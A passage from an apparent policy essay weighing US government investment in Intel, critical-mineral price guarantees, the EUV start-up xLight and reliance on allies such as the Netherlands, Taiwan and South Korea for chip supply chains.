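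Critics can reply that the American government is making mistakes that China has already made. Chinese government funds tend to prefer older and larger companies, and Washington's largest investment went to a 57-year-old chipmaker that had fallen behind. A price guarantee for one miner makes it harder for others to compete unless they get one too. The government also regulates the companies it has invested in, and decides which of their rivals may export to China. Even an honest official might hesitate to make a decision that cuts the value of a public stake by billions.

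I find the case for public money much stronger for minerals than for Intel. American companies use about $210 million of gallium a year at today's inflated prices, and even at a market price of $60 a kilogram, the NdPr guarantee would cost only about $200 million. Both sums are small compared with the damage a long embargo could do. A competitive foundry would need tens of billions of dollars, and money alone has not solved Intel's technical problems. The Pentagon could improve the mineral programme by letting several producers bid for price guarantees and awarding contracts to those that ask for the lowest minimum price.

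The alternative is to rely on allies, which is unavoidable for lithography. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines. ASML spent about 40 times as much developing EUV, and xLight would still depend on ASML for the rest of the machine. A publicly funded American maker of the whole machine would probably take more than a decade to build, and it would duplicate a supplier whose government is friendly.

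Reliance on allies works less well when the danger is geographic. During a war over Taiwan, the Netherlands could keep selling chipmaking machines, but Taiwan might be unable to keep supplying chips. This is a good reason to subsidise TSMC's plants in Arizona, even though the company is already a willing supplier. The United States also needs to treat allied companies as partners. In September 2025, American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia, only weeks after Seoul had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. New chip plants will need foreign engineers too, because few Americans have built one at the leading edge.
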